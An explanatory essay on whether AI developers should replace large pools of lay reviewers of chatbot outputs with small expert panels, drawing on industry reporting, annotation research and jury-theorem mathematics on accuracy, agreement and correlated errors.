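# Replacing human reviewers of AI outputs with smaller panels of experts: effects on accuracy, consistency and error rates

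## Who reviews AI outputs and what changes when a small expert panel takes over

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A reviewer might choose the better of two chatbot answers, score a summary out of ten or mark code as broken. The company uses these judgments to train the system, measure its quality and decide whether it is ready to release. For years most reviewers were crowd workers and general contractors. More recently, some developers have given part of the work to doctors, accountants, engineers and other specialists, at higher pay and sometimes in smaller numbers.

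A lay reviewer is a person who judges AI outputs without specialist knowledge of the subject, such as a crowd worker, a generalist contractor or an ordinary user. An expert checker is a person whom a company picked for training, credentials or proven skill in the task. A person can have one of these qualifications without the others. For example, a licensed pharmacist may check chatbot answers carelessly and fail a checking test that a careful amateur passes. A verdict is one reviewer's judgment of one output, and a panel is the group of reviewers whose verdicts on the same output a company combines.

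### Four jobs, one medical answer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she takes lisinopril for her blood pressure and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen with food is fine. The reply is friendly and clear, but it omits that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys, especially in older patients and those who also take a diuretic.

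During training, a reviewer sees this reply next to one or more alternatives and ranks them. Developers use many thousands of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a reviewer would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to favour replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use it, according to Wong's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* (2023), an article in The Atlantic. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes one such operation at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think each user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated replies. Their instructions ask for accurate help in a clear and "appropriately warm" style. A reviewer who knows no pharmacology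 can judge the warmth of the ibuprofen reply, and may rank it above a fussier one that warns about kidneys. If enough reviewers do the same, the training pushes the chatbot towards leaving the warning out.

In an evaluation, the question belongs to a fixed test set. A grader compares the reply with a list of points that a good answer must contain and gives it, say, three out of five. The grade goes into an average that the developer uses to compare versions and customers use to compare products, but it need not change the model. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists and supplies their work to AI developers, also sells evaluations of this kind to other businesses. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive (Foody, 2026), describes how the company builds them with people from the customer's field, around the customer's actual workflows.

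Testers who work on a model before release try instead to find the version of the question that produces a dangerous reply. A tester might add that the user is 74 and takes a diuretic, or that she has already taken ibuprofen for a week and feels unwell. One confirmed failure can matter more in this testing than the average result over a thousand ordinary questions.

The last job is checking outputs in use. A clinic might let a chatbot draft replies to patients' messages and have a nurse read each draft before it is sent, making the nurse the last person who can stop a mistake. Other checks happen after the chatbot has replied and cover only some conversations. Cox notes that OpenAI separately reviews chats when it detects that a user is planning to hurt someone.

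A company can staff each of these jobs differently. For example, it may hire physicians to grade its medical evaluations while generalists still supply nearly all of the preference data used in training. A headline about a developer "replacing its reviewers" may therefore refer to only one of the four jobs.

### What else changes along with skill

Take a developer with 300 lay reviewers, each of whom gives 40 verdicts a day on medical answers, with three reviewers to every answer. That makes 12,000 verdicts on 4,000 answers. The developer replaces them with 20 physicians, who read more slowly and give 20 verdicts a day each, one physician to an answer: 400 verdicts on 400 answers. (The numbers are invented, but the direction of each change is typical of a small expert panel.)

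The reviewers are presumably more skilled now. Each output has one reviewer instead of three, so nobody can outvote a physician who misreads an answer. The panel also reads 90% fewer outputs. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 answers used to reach a reviewer about twice a day, and now does so about once in five days. The lay reviewers might well have missed it, but the physicians have no chance to catch it in answers they don't read. The twenty physicians also share a professional training and probably a good deal else. This hardly matters when they check a drug interaction, but it may matter a lot when they judge whether a reply sounds condescending to a patient.

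Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 85% after the switch. These two percentages alone don't show how much the physicians' skill contributed. It could be more than ten points, because going from three reviewers to one would normally lower accuracy, as long as the lay reviewers were right more often than not and did not all make the same mistakes. It could also be less, if the developer gave the physicians better instructions or more time. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to give the same answers to single lay reviewers and single physicians under the same instructions, and then vary the size of each panel. A study that changes several things at once can still help a manager choose between two complete arrangements, but it won't show her which part of the better one she could have had for less money.

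Lay and expert reviewers tend to differ in pay and time as well as in knowledge, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of expertise. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers that a branch of the union ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour, and about 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union has an interest in such findings and the sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But if a hurried contractor on $15 an hour does worse than an unhurried specialist on $95, some of the gap may come from time pressure rather than a lack of expertise.

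### Counting errors and agreement

Scoring reviewers requires a reference verdict for each output, which is the judgment treated as correct. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 chatbot answers, of which 80 are good and 20 are faulty according to the reference verdicts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 76 | 70 |
| Good answers marked as faulty (false rejections) | 4 | 10 |
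| Faulty answers passed as good (false acceptances) | 8 | 2 |
| Faulty answers marked as faulty | 12 | 18 |
| Verdicts that match the reference | 88 | 88 |

Both reviewers are 88% accurate, but a clinic would be unwise to treat them as interchangeable. Reviewer A passes 8 of the 20 faulty answers, a false acceptance rate of 40%, while Reviewer B passes 2, a rate of 10%. However, B wrongly rejects 12.5% of the good answers, compared with A's 5%. A reviewer who passed everything unread would be 80% accurate, which is one reason to distrust an accuracy figure reported without both error rates. Error rates also depend on the denominator. A's eight false acceptances are 40% of the faulty answers but only about 10% of the answers A passed, and an author can honestly report either number.

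Reliability is how much repeated or independent verdicts on the same outputs agree, whether or not they are right. Validity is how well the verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. If ten lay reviewers all call the ibuprofen reply excellent because it is friendly and clear, their verdicts are perfectly reliable on that reply but don't measure its medical safety. On questions with one right answer, low reliability limits the average accuracy of a pair of checkers, because they cannot both be right when they disagree.

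Experts usually set the reference verdicts, which complicates any test of experts. If the physicians who wrote the reference share a mistaken belief with the physicians being tested, the test counts the mistake as correct. Voting does not remove correlated errors, which are errors that panel members tend to make on the same outputs.

Percentage agreement is misleading in much the same way as percentage accuracy. Two reviewers who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree on about 68% of them. Researchers therefore prefer measures that allow for chance, such as kappa and alpha. Basic kappa applies to two reviewers who sort outputs into categories. Alpha applies to any number of reviewers, allows for missing verdicts, and can be used with scores as well as categories. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

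For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the raters. They report it either for one rater or for the average of a panel, and the panel figure is generally higher because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. Comparing the ICC of a ten-person lay average with the ICC of a single expert therefore makes the individual lay reviewers look more reliable than they are.

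### What developers have done

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the most visible change. On the evening of 12 September 2025 it emailed at least 500 members of its data annotation team, who trained the chatbot Grok, to tell them that it was cutting back its generalist "AI tutors", according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The team had about 1,500 members, and Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts it at about 1,000 after the cut. Both accounts draw on the same reporting by Business Insider, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The other half of the plan came from xAI itself, which announced on the social network X that it would immediately enlarge its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Neither article gives the number of specialists from which the tenfold growth was to start.

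The case is harder to use as evidence about review for two reasons. The Decoder reported that just before the layoffs, xAI made staff take skills tests that would determine their future roles. If xAI used the results to decide whom to keep, any later improvement could come from losing its weakest workers as much as from hiring scientists. The tutors also do more than review. According to Engadget, the specialists label and annotate data but also create their own, including audio recordings and video sessions.

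xAI went on recruiting into 2026. It was looking for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Then, on 3 June, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported a halt. The fuller Spanish version, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, makes this look less like a change of mind. Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter called the pause temporary and put it down at least partly to an overloaded personnel department that often could not process new candidates. They also described another round of layoffs in early March. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

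Six days later the team still included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). This suggests a smaller and more specialised workforce than the 1,500 people of early September 2025, but "hundreds" is too vague to show by how much, or whether the tenfold increase ever happened.

Other developers do not fit this pattern well. Bloomberg reports that xAI's rivals, unlike xAI, typically rely on large numbers of contractors from outside firms, and reports on OpenAI support this. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, though it is unclear whether that figure applies to one project or several combined. Some of these contractors check the work of others, so there is more than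 one layer of review.

Two of the contractors whom Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, whose spokesperson described its workers as "experts". Mercor's use of that word deserves some caution. Foody writes of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". In July 2026, Mercor's website gave total payments to the network as $4 million a day, which would be 80 cents a day for each of five million people. The website also gives a figure of tens of thousands of professionals who earn more than $95 an hour on average. At $95 an hour, $4 million would pay for about 42,000 hours, or some 5,000 people working eight hours a day. At $21 an hour, it would pay for about 24,000 people. The five million is therefore probably a count of people registered with Mercor, of whom probably thousands or tens of thousands work on any given day.

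The $21 an hour is a rate Mercor has paid. Business Insider reported that a Mercor project codenamed Musen had more than 5,000 people at its peak, and that soon after Mercor ended it, contractors got offers on a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. The new rate is within a dollar of the median wage in the union's survey. A company that sells expertise can evidently run very large projects at close to crowd-work pay, so any conclusion about "experts" depends on which qualification the word stands for.

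Even so, there has been a partial shift towards experts. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, began with a large number of contractors who labelled text and images and gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that Amazon would close Mechanical Turk, its 2005 marketplace for small online tasks, to new customers from 30 July 2026, and that AI labs now tend to use specialised vendors with vetted experts. A month later, TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gave 30 September as the date for permanent closure of the service, which had once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks. Vetted workforces can still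 be enormous, however, and the reports point to a move to both experts and fewer people only at xAI.

None of these companies appears to have published its reviewers' accuracy, agreement or error rates from before and after such a change. Better benchmark scores for a later version of Grok would not isolate the effect of changing reviewers, because a developer also changes the model, the data and the computing power between versions. A company could measure the effect fairly simply by having the generalists, before they leave, and the incoming specialists judge the same few hundred outputs, then scoring both groups against reference verdicts that neither group wrote. xAI had its staff take skills tests just before it dismissed 500 of them, but the reports of the layoffs don't include the results.

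## The argument for a small expert panel and what a reviewer's verdict is for

Without error rates from before and after a switch, the case for a small expert panel is mostly an argument from general principles. It has five premises:

1. Each output has a correct verdict.
2. Experts reach that verdict more often than lay reviewers do.
3. The experts' extra skill outweighs the loss of numbers.
4. The experts don't all make the same mistakes.
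5. The smaller panel can still read enough outputs.

All five are plausible when the question is whether two drugs interact, but at least one is doubtful for much of what reviewers judge.

### What would make each premise false

An output has no correct verdict if reasonable people disagree about it and nothing beyond their opinions could settle the matter. Whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril is a question of fact, but whether a chatbot's reply about them is warm enough is mostly a matter of opinion. A developer can't tell the two kinds of question apart by checking whether its reviewers agree, because a detailed rulebook can produce agreement on matters of opinion too. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as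 hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those who had a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those who had detailed guidelines. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the last group agreed more because it knew more about hate speech. A developer whose lay reviewers disagree might therefore try rewriting the instructions before hiring experts.

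Experts may have no advantage if the company picked them for the wrong qualification, or if anybody could see the faults. *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by the consultant Hamel Husain and his co-teacher Shreya Shankar, gives examples of faults that an outsider can spot in specialised products. For instance, a text-message chatbot loses track of the conversation when a person sends many short, broken-up messages, or an assistant asks no follow-up question when a request is obviously vague.

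Experts' greater skill may not make up for having fewer reviewers if each lay reviewer is right more often than not and lay reviewers err independently. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the panel grows, according to Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, object that real voters almost never meet these conditions, though weaker versions of the theorem exist. They also note that the theorem applies equally to a panel of experts. It therefore supports using more reviewers, which a company could do by hiring more physicians.

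If experts share misconceptions from their training, a second or a fifth expert adds little. Lay reviewers share mistakes too, so the comparison depends on which group's errors overlap more.

A panel may read too few answers because experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on automated judges of AI outputs, puts an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that sometimes take several hours. At that rate, spending one hour on each of 400 answers would cost $200,000. Experts can also lose patience. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person team at a US university for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The university's teaching consultants, who served as the experts, tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design evaluation criteria.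 The team filled the gaps with augmented data, its own judgment and scores from a language model. This is only one team, but it shows that an evaluation called "expert" can rely on much more than experts' judgments.

A company can remedy some of these failures by paying for more reading time or recruiting experts who trained in different places. But recruiting more experts won't help if an output has no correct verdict.

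### One expert as final judge

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to use a panel of one, a domain expert who acts as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Other people can offer opinions, but the expert decides. If a company feels that it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain suspects that its product's scope is too broad.

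Husain makes a fuller case in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, which draws on his work with more than 30 companies. People inside a company often disagree about how well its AI performs, and a single judge gives developers a consistent standard to work towards. The expert usually can't state that standard fully in advance, so Husain has her mark each output as pass or fail and write a critique that a new employee could understand. She works out what she expects as she goes, and becomes invested in the product. Husain is also wary of outside labelling firms, because their staff lack the expert's tacit knowledge and the developers no longer see the failures themselves.

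He deals with limited reading capacity by reading less, and more carefully. He starts with about 30 examples and continues until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. *AI Evals* recommends a pool of roughly 100 varied records over superficial labels on thousands. That seems sensible for finding common faults, but a fault that occurs once in 2,000 answers has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a random 100.

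Husain says that large organisations, and companies that work across different fields or cultures, may need several reviewers. These reviewers should label the same examples separately, measure their agreement, then discuss the disputed cases and improve the rules. For outputs in a foreign language, the guide recommends a reviewer who knows the culture as well as the language. It also warns against choosing a superior as the judge for convenience, and says that a company which must rely on its leaders should check their assumptions against user feedback. The guide describes its advice as "sharp opinions" that are "not universal truths".

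This advice comes from experience and is given without error rates, and the reasons for it concern consistency and speed more than accuracy. A single judge produces no conflicting verdicts, but a conflict is often the first sign that someone has made a mistake. One person isn't perfectly consistent either. The guide itself describes "criteria drift", in which a reviewer's idea of a good output changes as she sees more of them. Any blind spot she has also affects every output she reads.

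A small company may reasonably accept all this in return for quick decisions. But Husain's expert has two jobs. The lawyer judges whether a summary misstates a contract and decides what the product's users ought to get. Her training clearly qualifies her for the first.

### Extension, evidence and authority

When a developer disagrees with a reviewer, whether it should overrule her or change its mind depends on why it wanted her verdict. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

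In the extension model, reviewers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every output. The designers can overrule any verdict they disagree with. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for selecting reviewers.

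On the evidence model, reviewers tell the designers something they don't already know, either about the world or about what some community thinks. The designers would be irrational to ignore it. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because the company mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

Under the authority model, a verdict counts because of who gives it. A random or representative group of the public acts as a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. A single reviewer does not have that standing. The developer must also agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by the group's decisions.

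These purposes call for different panels, as Coyne explains:

| What the verdict is for | Whom to select | How to check verdicts | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement | Usually a single yes or no |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement | Usually a single yes or no |
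| Evidence about community views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Avoid both of those checks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Avoid both of those checks | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

For a drug dose, a reference verdict from a prescribing guide would seem to be a better test than agreement.

Some combinations of these models make no sense. A company that drops reviewers for disagreeing with its designers can't also claim that the rest speak for the public. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers want the output to be factually right, in which case they should select people who know the facts. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selects jurors at random. Coyne also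 warns against advertising one model while practising another. If a company says that doctors decide but secretly keeps the final decision for itself, it appears to hand them responsibility for harm when it is still responsible.

### A drug dose, a joke and a political question

If a chatbot tells a healthy adult that she can take eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum, the developer needs reviewers who can tell whether that dose is safe. A reviewer who doesn't know the limit has little to contribute, and two such reviewers who like the reply's tone could outvote a pharmacist. Taking them off the panel should improve the verdict, and it doesn't wrong them, because the toxicity of paracetamol doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

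Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and the chatbot jokes about the groom's stammer. Whether this is offensive depends on what people think, so the developer needs evidence about community views. Coyne allows that some individuals may be unusually good at judging these views, but the default is to ask a representative group. If 30% of the group object, a majority vote will record the joke as acceptable and discard their objections, even though the objectors may include most of the people with a stammer. Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a study that used 641 people to label 15 examples. Three experts can't replace a sample of that size, though they might guess its result.

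Finally, a user asks whether the state should execute murderers. The chatbot could argue for one side, set out both or decline to answer. Criminologists can check what it says about deterrence, but that doesn't entitle them to choose among these responses for everyone who uses it. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was arguing against giving economists more votes. He thinks expertise justifies political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise.

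Coyne's political example is harder to accept. He asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, and he recommends the authority model even though the question has a factual answer. If a representative panel voted for refusal, the chatbot would then have to withhold the correct answer.

His case is stronger on the death penalty. If lay reviewers were deciding as representatives of the public, replacing them with experts removes the basis of the verdict, however good the experts are. The same change can therefore improve the answer about paracetamol but leave the answer about the death penalty without a public mandate.

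Most lay workforces probably never had that mandate. xAI's generalist tutors, for example, were paid staff, not a sample of the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes to remedy this by replacing ad hoc pools with panels chosen by lottery under demographic quotas, or by weighting reviewers to similar effect, though it concedes that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people about the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements, but it made the choice itself, so in Coyne's terms the respondents supplied evidence. OpenAI also collected rankings and criteria from about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a dataset called CoVal, whose stated purpose is to show trade-offs between values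 rather than describe one correct answer.

The public could also take part earlier, when the rules are chosen. Steingrüber and Baum regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to put rules into a model, and treat the choice of rules as a separate question. A representative assembly could decide how a chatbot should handle questions about the death penalty, and a few trained checkers could then apply its decision. In that case, dismissing lay reviewers would not make the process less democratic.

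### Whether reviewers can have authority

One objection to Coyne's authority model is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking on chatbot replies. Coyne responds that he means only the ability to give somewhat binding reasons to people who disagree, on grounds other than knowledge. Another objection is that developers ask reviewers whether an output is harmful or helpful, which sounds like a request for evidence. Coyne replies that many such questions are too open or too hard to have a definite answer, and that "which do you prefer?" needn't be a question about any fact.

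It is harder to see how reviewers can have independent authority over the company that hires them. Coyne compares them to independent agencies, which governments create and then leave alone. This works in principle, but an agency usually has a legal charter, while a company can dismiss its reviewers quickly, as xAI did when it cut about 500 tutors in one evening. A panel that the company can dissolve when it dislikes a decision would probably be only advisory.

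How much this matters depends partly on whether users have alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a chatbot's refusal doesn't coerce users who can easily switch to another, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't force anyone to give up meat. They also doubt that voting alone solves the problem, because people can reasonably reject the voting rules, and what everyone accepts may be too minimal to guide a chatbot. They favour combining expert judgment with targeted public input but don't specify the mix.

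### Splitting the verdict

Coyne's main recommendation is to replace the single overall verdict with separate verdicts from different groups. For the ibuprofen reply, pharmacists could judge the drug information, the company's staff could judge the house style, and a representative group of patients could judge whether the reply sounds condescending. Each group would have its own instructions and method of combining verdicts.

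Separate questions would also be clearer. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told reviewers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious reviewer might wonder whether to apply company policy, her own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why reviewers often disagree. If he is right, a developer could wrongly blame its lay reviewers for disagreements that its instructions caused, and pay experts several times as much to follow the same instructions.

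Splitting the work takes more computing power, and Coyne accepts that at some point further divisions won't be worth it. He cites one study in which separate judgments of each aspect worked better than overall ones. He leaves open how to combine the separate judgments. The pharmacists may insist on a kidney warning that patients find cold and alarming, and the developer must decide how much each verdict counts in training. Coyne points out that any overall score already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it openly. The weights could come from the designers, experts or representatives of the public, but he doesn't say which.

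## How reviewer skill, panel size and shared errors determine accuracy

Suppose three lay reviewers each judge 65% of outputs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority verdict is right about 72% of the time. Replacing them with one expert reduces accuracy if she is right 70% of the time and improves it if she is right 85% of the time. The number of lay reviewers needed to match her depends on how often they are wrong about the same outputs.

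### Independent reviewers

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how the accuracy of a majority depends on the number of people voting. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and that one voter's success makes another's no more or less likely. If the number of voters n is odd, so that ties can't happen, the majority is right with probability

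P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from a panel of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k reviewers are right, and the sum includes every k that makes a majority. For three reviewers, the sum is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.718 when p is 0.65.

As the panel grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above one half, but falls towards 0 if p is below it.

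| Reviewers on the panel | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 65% of the time | Each right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| 3 | 35% | 72% | 94% |
| 5 | 32% | 76% | 97% |
| 11 | 25% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 25 | 15% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Eleven lay reviewers at 65% accuracy therefore match one expert at 85%, 25 match three such experts, and 39 match five. Which option costs less depends on pay and reading speed. If a lay reviewer earns $15 an hour and gives 40 verdicts in an eight-hour day, each verdict costs $3. An expert who earns $95 an hour and gives 20 verdicts a day costs $38 per verdict. Eleven lay verdicts cost $33, so on these figures a panel of eleven lay reviewers is about as accurate and as expensive as one expert.

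Extra members also reduce the harm from a bad appointment. If one of five experts is guessing, majority accuracy falls from 97% to 94%, the same as for a panel of three good experts. If the same five people each judge a separate fifth of the outputs, nobody can outvote the guesser, and overall accuracy falls from 85% to 78%.

The left-hand column applies when an output misleads most of the people who read it, as the friendly ibuprofen reply that omits the kidney warning could. Voting makes a panel more likely to reach the verdict its members usually reach, even when that verdict is wrong. If each lay reviewer has a 40% chance of marking the reply as faulty, a panel of 25 will do so only 15% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one of them at random.

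Condorcet's theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, but *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends it to other kinds of judgment, such as scores, when the panel takes the median. The median is also less affected than the average by one reviewer's extreme score.

All this assumes that p stays fixed as the panel grows, which is unrealistic if the reviewers share a limited number of hours. *More, better or different?* (2024) models voters who become more competent as they spend longer on a question. When the total time is fixed, a group does worse than one person unless working as a group makes its members learn sufficiently faster. A developer that splits an hour of reviewing time among ten people may therefore get a less accurate verdict than if one person used the full hour.

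### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their verdicts may have common causes, such as the evidence they see, the concepts they learned or a distracting room, and these usually make their errors coincide. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels have this problem because every member works from the same body of evidence. If a chatbot supports a false claim with a convincing quotation from a study that doesn't exist, every reviewer reads the same quotation, so adding reviewers adds no evidence unless someone looks up the study.

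For averaged scores, a short calculation gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the right score plus an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The sum of n errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A panel of m independent reviewers would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

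m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of r = 0.2, 25 reviewers count as about 4.3 independent ones, and three count as about 2.1. The larger panel has more than eight times as many members but only about twice the effective size. At this correlation, a panel's effective size cannot exceed 1/r, which is five, however many reviewers it has. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

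The formula leaves out any error that is constant across outputs. If every reviewer scores warm replies half a point too high, the average score for those replies will be half a point too high no matter how many reviewers there are.

Several recent measurements of shared errors come from panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade outputs. They are only an analogy for human reviewers, but they show how far effective size can fall below the head count:

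- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about two effective votes from nine judges. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member on any of the data sets.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten carries only that much independent evidence.
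- *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, estimates 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges. This panel did outperform every individual judge.

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. This is consistent with the idea that a shared background produces shared mistakes, though 0.34 is still high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors, and that varying these factors did not eliminate them. If the same is true of people, recruiting physicians from different medical schools would help a panel but would not make its members independent.

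Experts may share misconceptions from their training, and they also copy one another. Until the 1960s, doctors routinely removed children's tonsils, often unnecessarily, so a parent who asked three doctors might have got the same bad advice three times. Lay reviewers share errors for other reasons. Many people believe that antibiotics cure colds, and almost anyone without legal training might accept a well-written contract clause that no court would enforce. Lay reviewers who follow the same instructions at the same hurried pace may also overlook the same things.

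It is hard to guess whether lay reviewers or experts have the higher correlation. If r is 0.1 among 25 lay reviewers and 0.5 among three experts, the effective sizes are 7.4 and 1.5. If the correlations are swapped, the effective sizes are 1.9 and 2.5, and the experts have the larger effective panel as well as the greater skill. A developer can estimate r by testing both groups on the same outputs and checking how often pairs of reviewers are wrong together.

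Effective size also depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 AI judges whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two votes on each of three tasks when measured by right and wrong verdicts, and between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn people when measured by how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion. A developer that wants to know what percentage of users would find a joke offensive therefore can't rely on an effective size calculated from factual errors.

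### Easy and hard outputs

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to be right on every output. Suppose instead that reviewers, judging independently of one another, are right 80% of the time on 70% of outputs and 40% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 68%.

| Reviewers on the panel | Majority right on easy outputs | Majority right on hard outputs | Majority right overall |
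|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 73% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% | 77% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 71% |

Accuracy peaks at about nine reviewers and then falls towards 70%, the share of easy outputs. A manager who put only the 68% average into Condorcet's formula would expect a panel of 25 to be right 97% of the time, but it is right 75% of the time. The mix of easy and hard outputs makes reviewers' errors correlated, even though no reviewer has seen another's verdict. When one reviewer is wrong, the output is more likely to be hard, so the next reviewer is more likely to be wrong too. Here the correlation between errors, r, is about 0.15.

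Using simulations and mathematical analysis, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos also found in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that groups of moderate size are often the most accurate when results are averaged over a realistic range of difficulty. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly chosen members when most tasks are easy for the group and a few are hard. A group of almost any size will probably get an easy question right. On a hard one, a small group may happen to include unusually many people who know the answer, whereas a large group will nearly always reflect the mistaken majority.

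This advantage is just luck, so it is a weak reason to prefer small panels. In the example, nine reviewers beat 25 overall because they are right on 27% of the hard outputs instead of 15%, but both figures are too low to justify releasing a medical chatbot. The result also depends on reviewers' accuracy being further above 50% on the easy outputs than it is below 50% on the hard ones. If reviewers are right 65% of the time on the easy outputs and 10% on the hard ones, a larger panel loses little accuracy on the hard ones, and going from one reviewer to 25 raises overall accuracy from 49% to 66%.

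Variation in difficulty seriously weakens the claim that eleven lay reviewers can replace one expert. Suppose that lay reviewers are right 65% of the time on average, but that their accuracy varies across outputs, following a beta distribution, by enough to produce an error correlation of 0.2. Three reviewers then reach 69%, instead of the 72% they would reach with independent errors. Even an unlimited number would reach only 75%, because most reviewers are wrong on the other quarter of outputs, so no lay panel could match the expert's 85%. The ceiling depends on how difficulty varies, but there is one whenever most reviewers get some outputs wrong.

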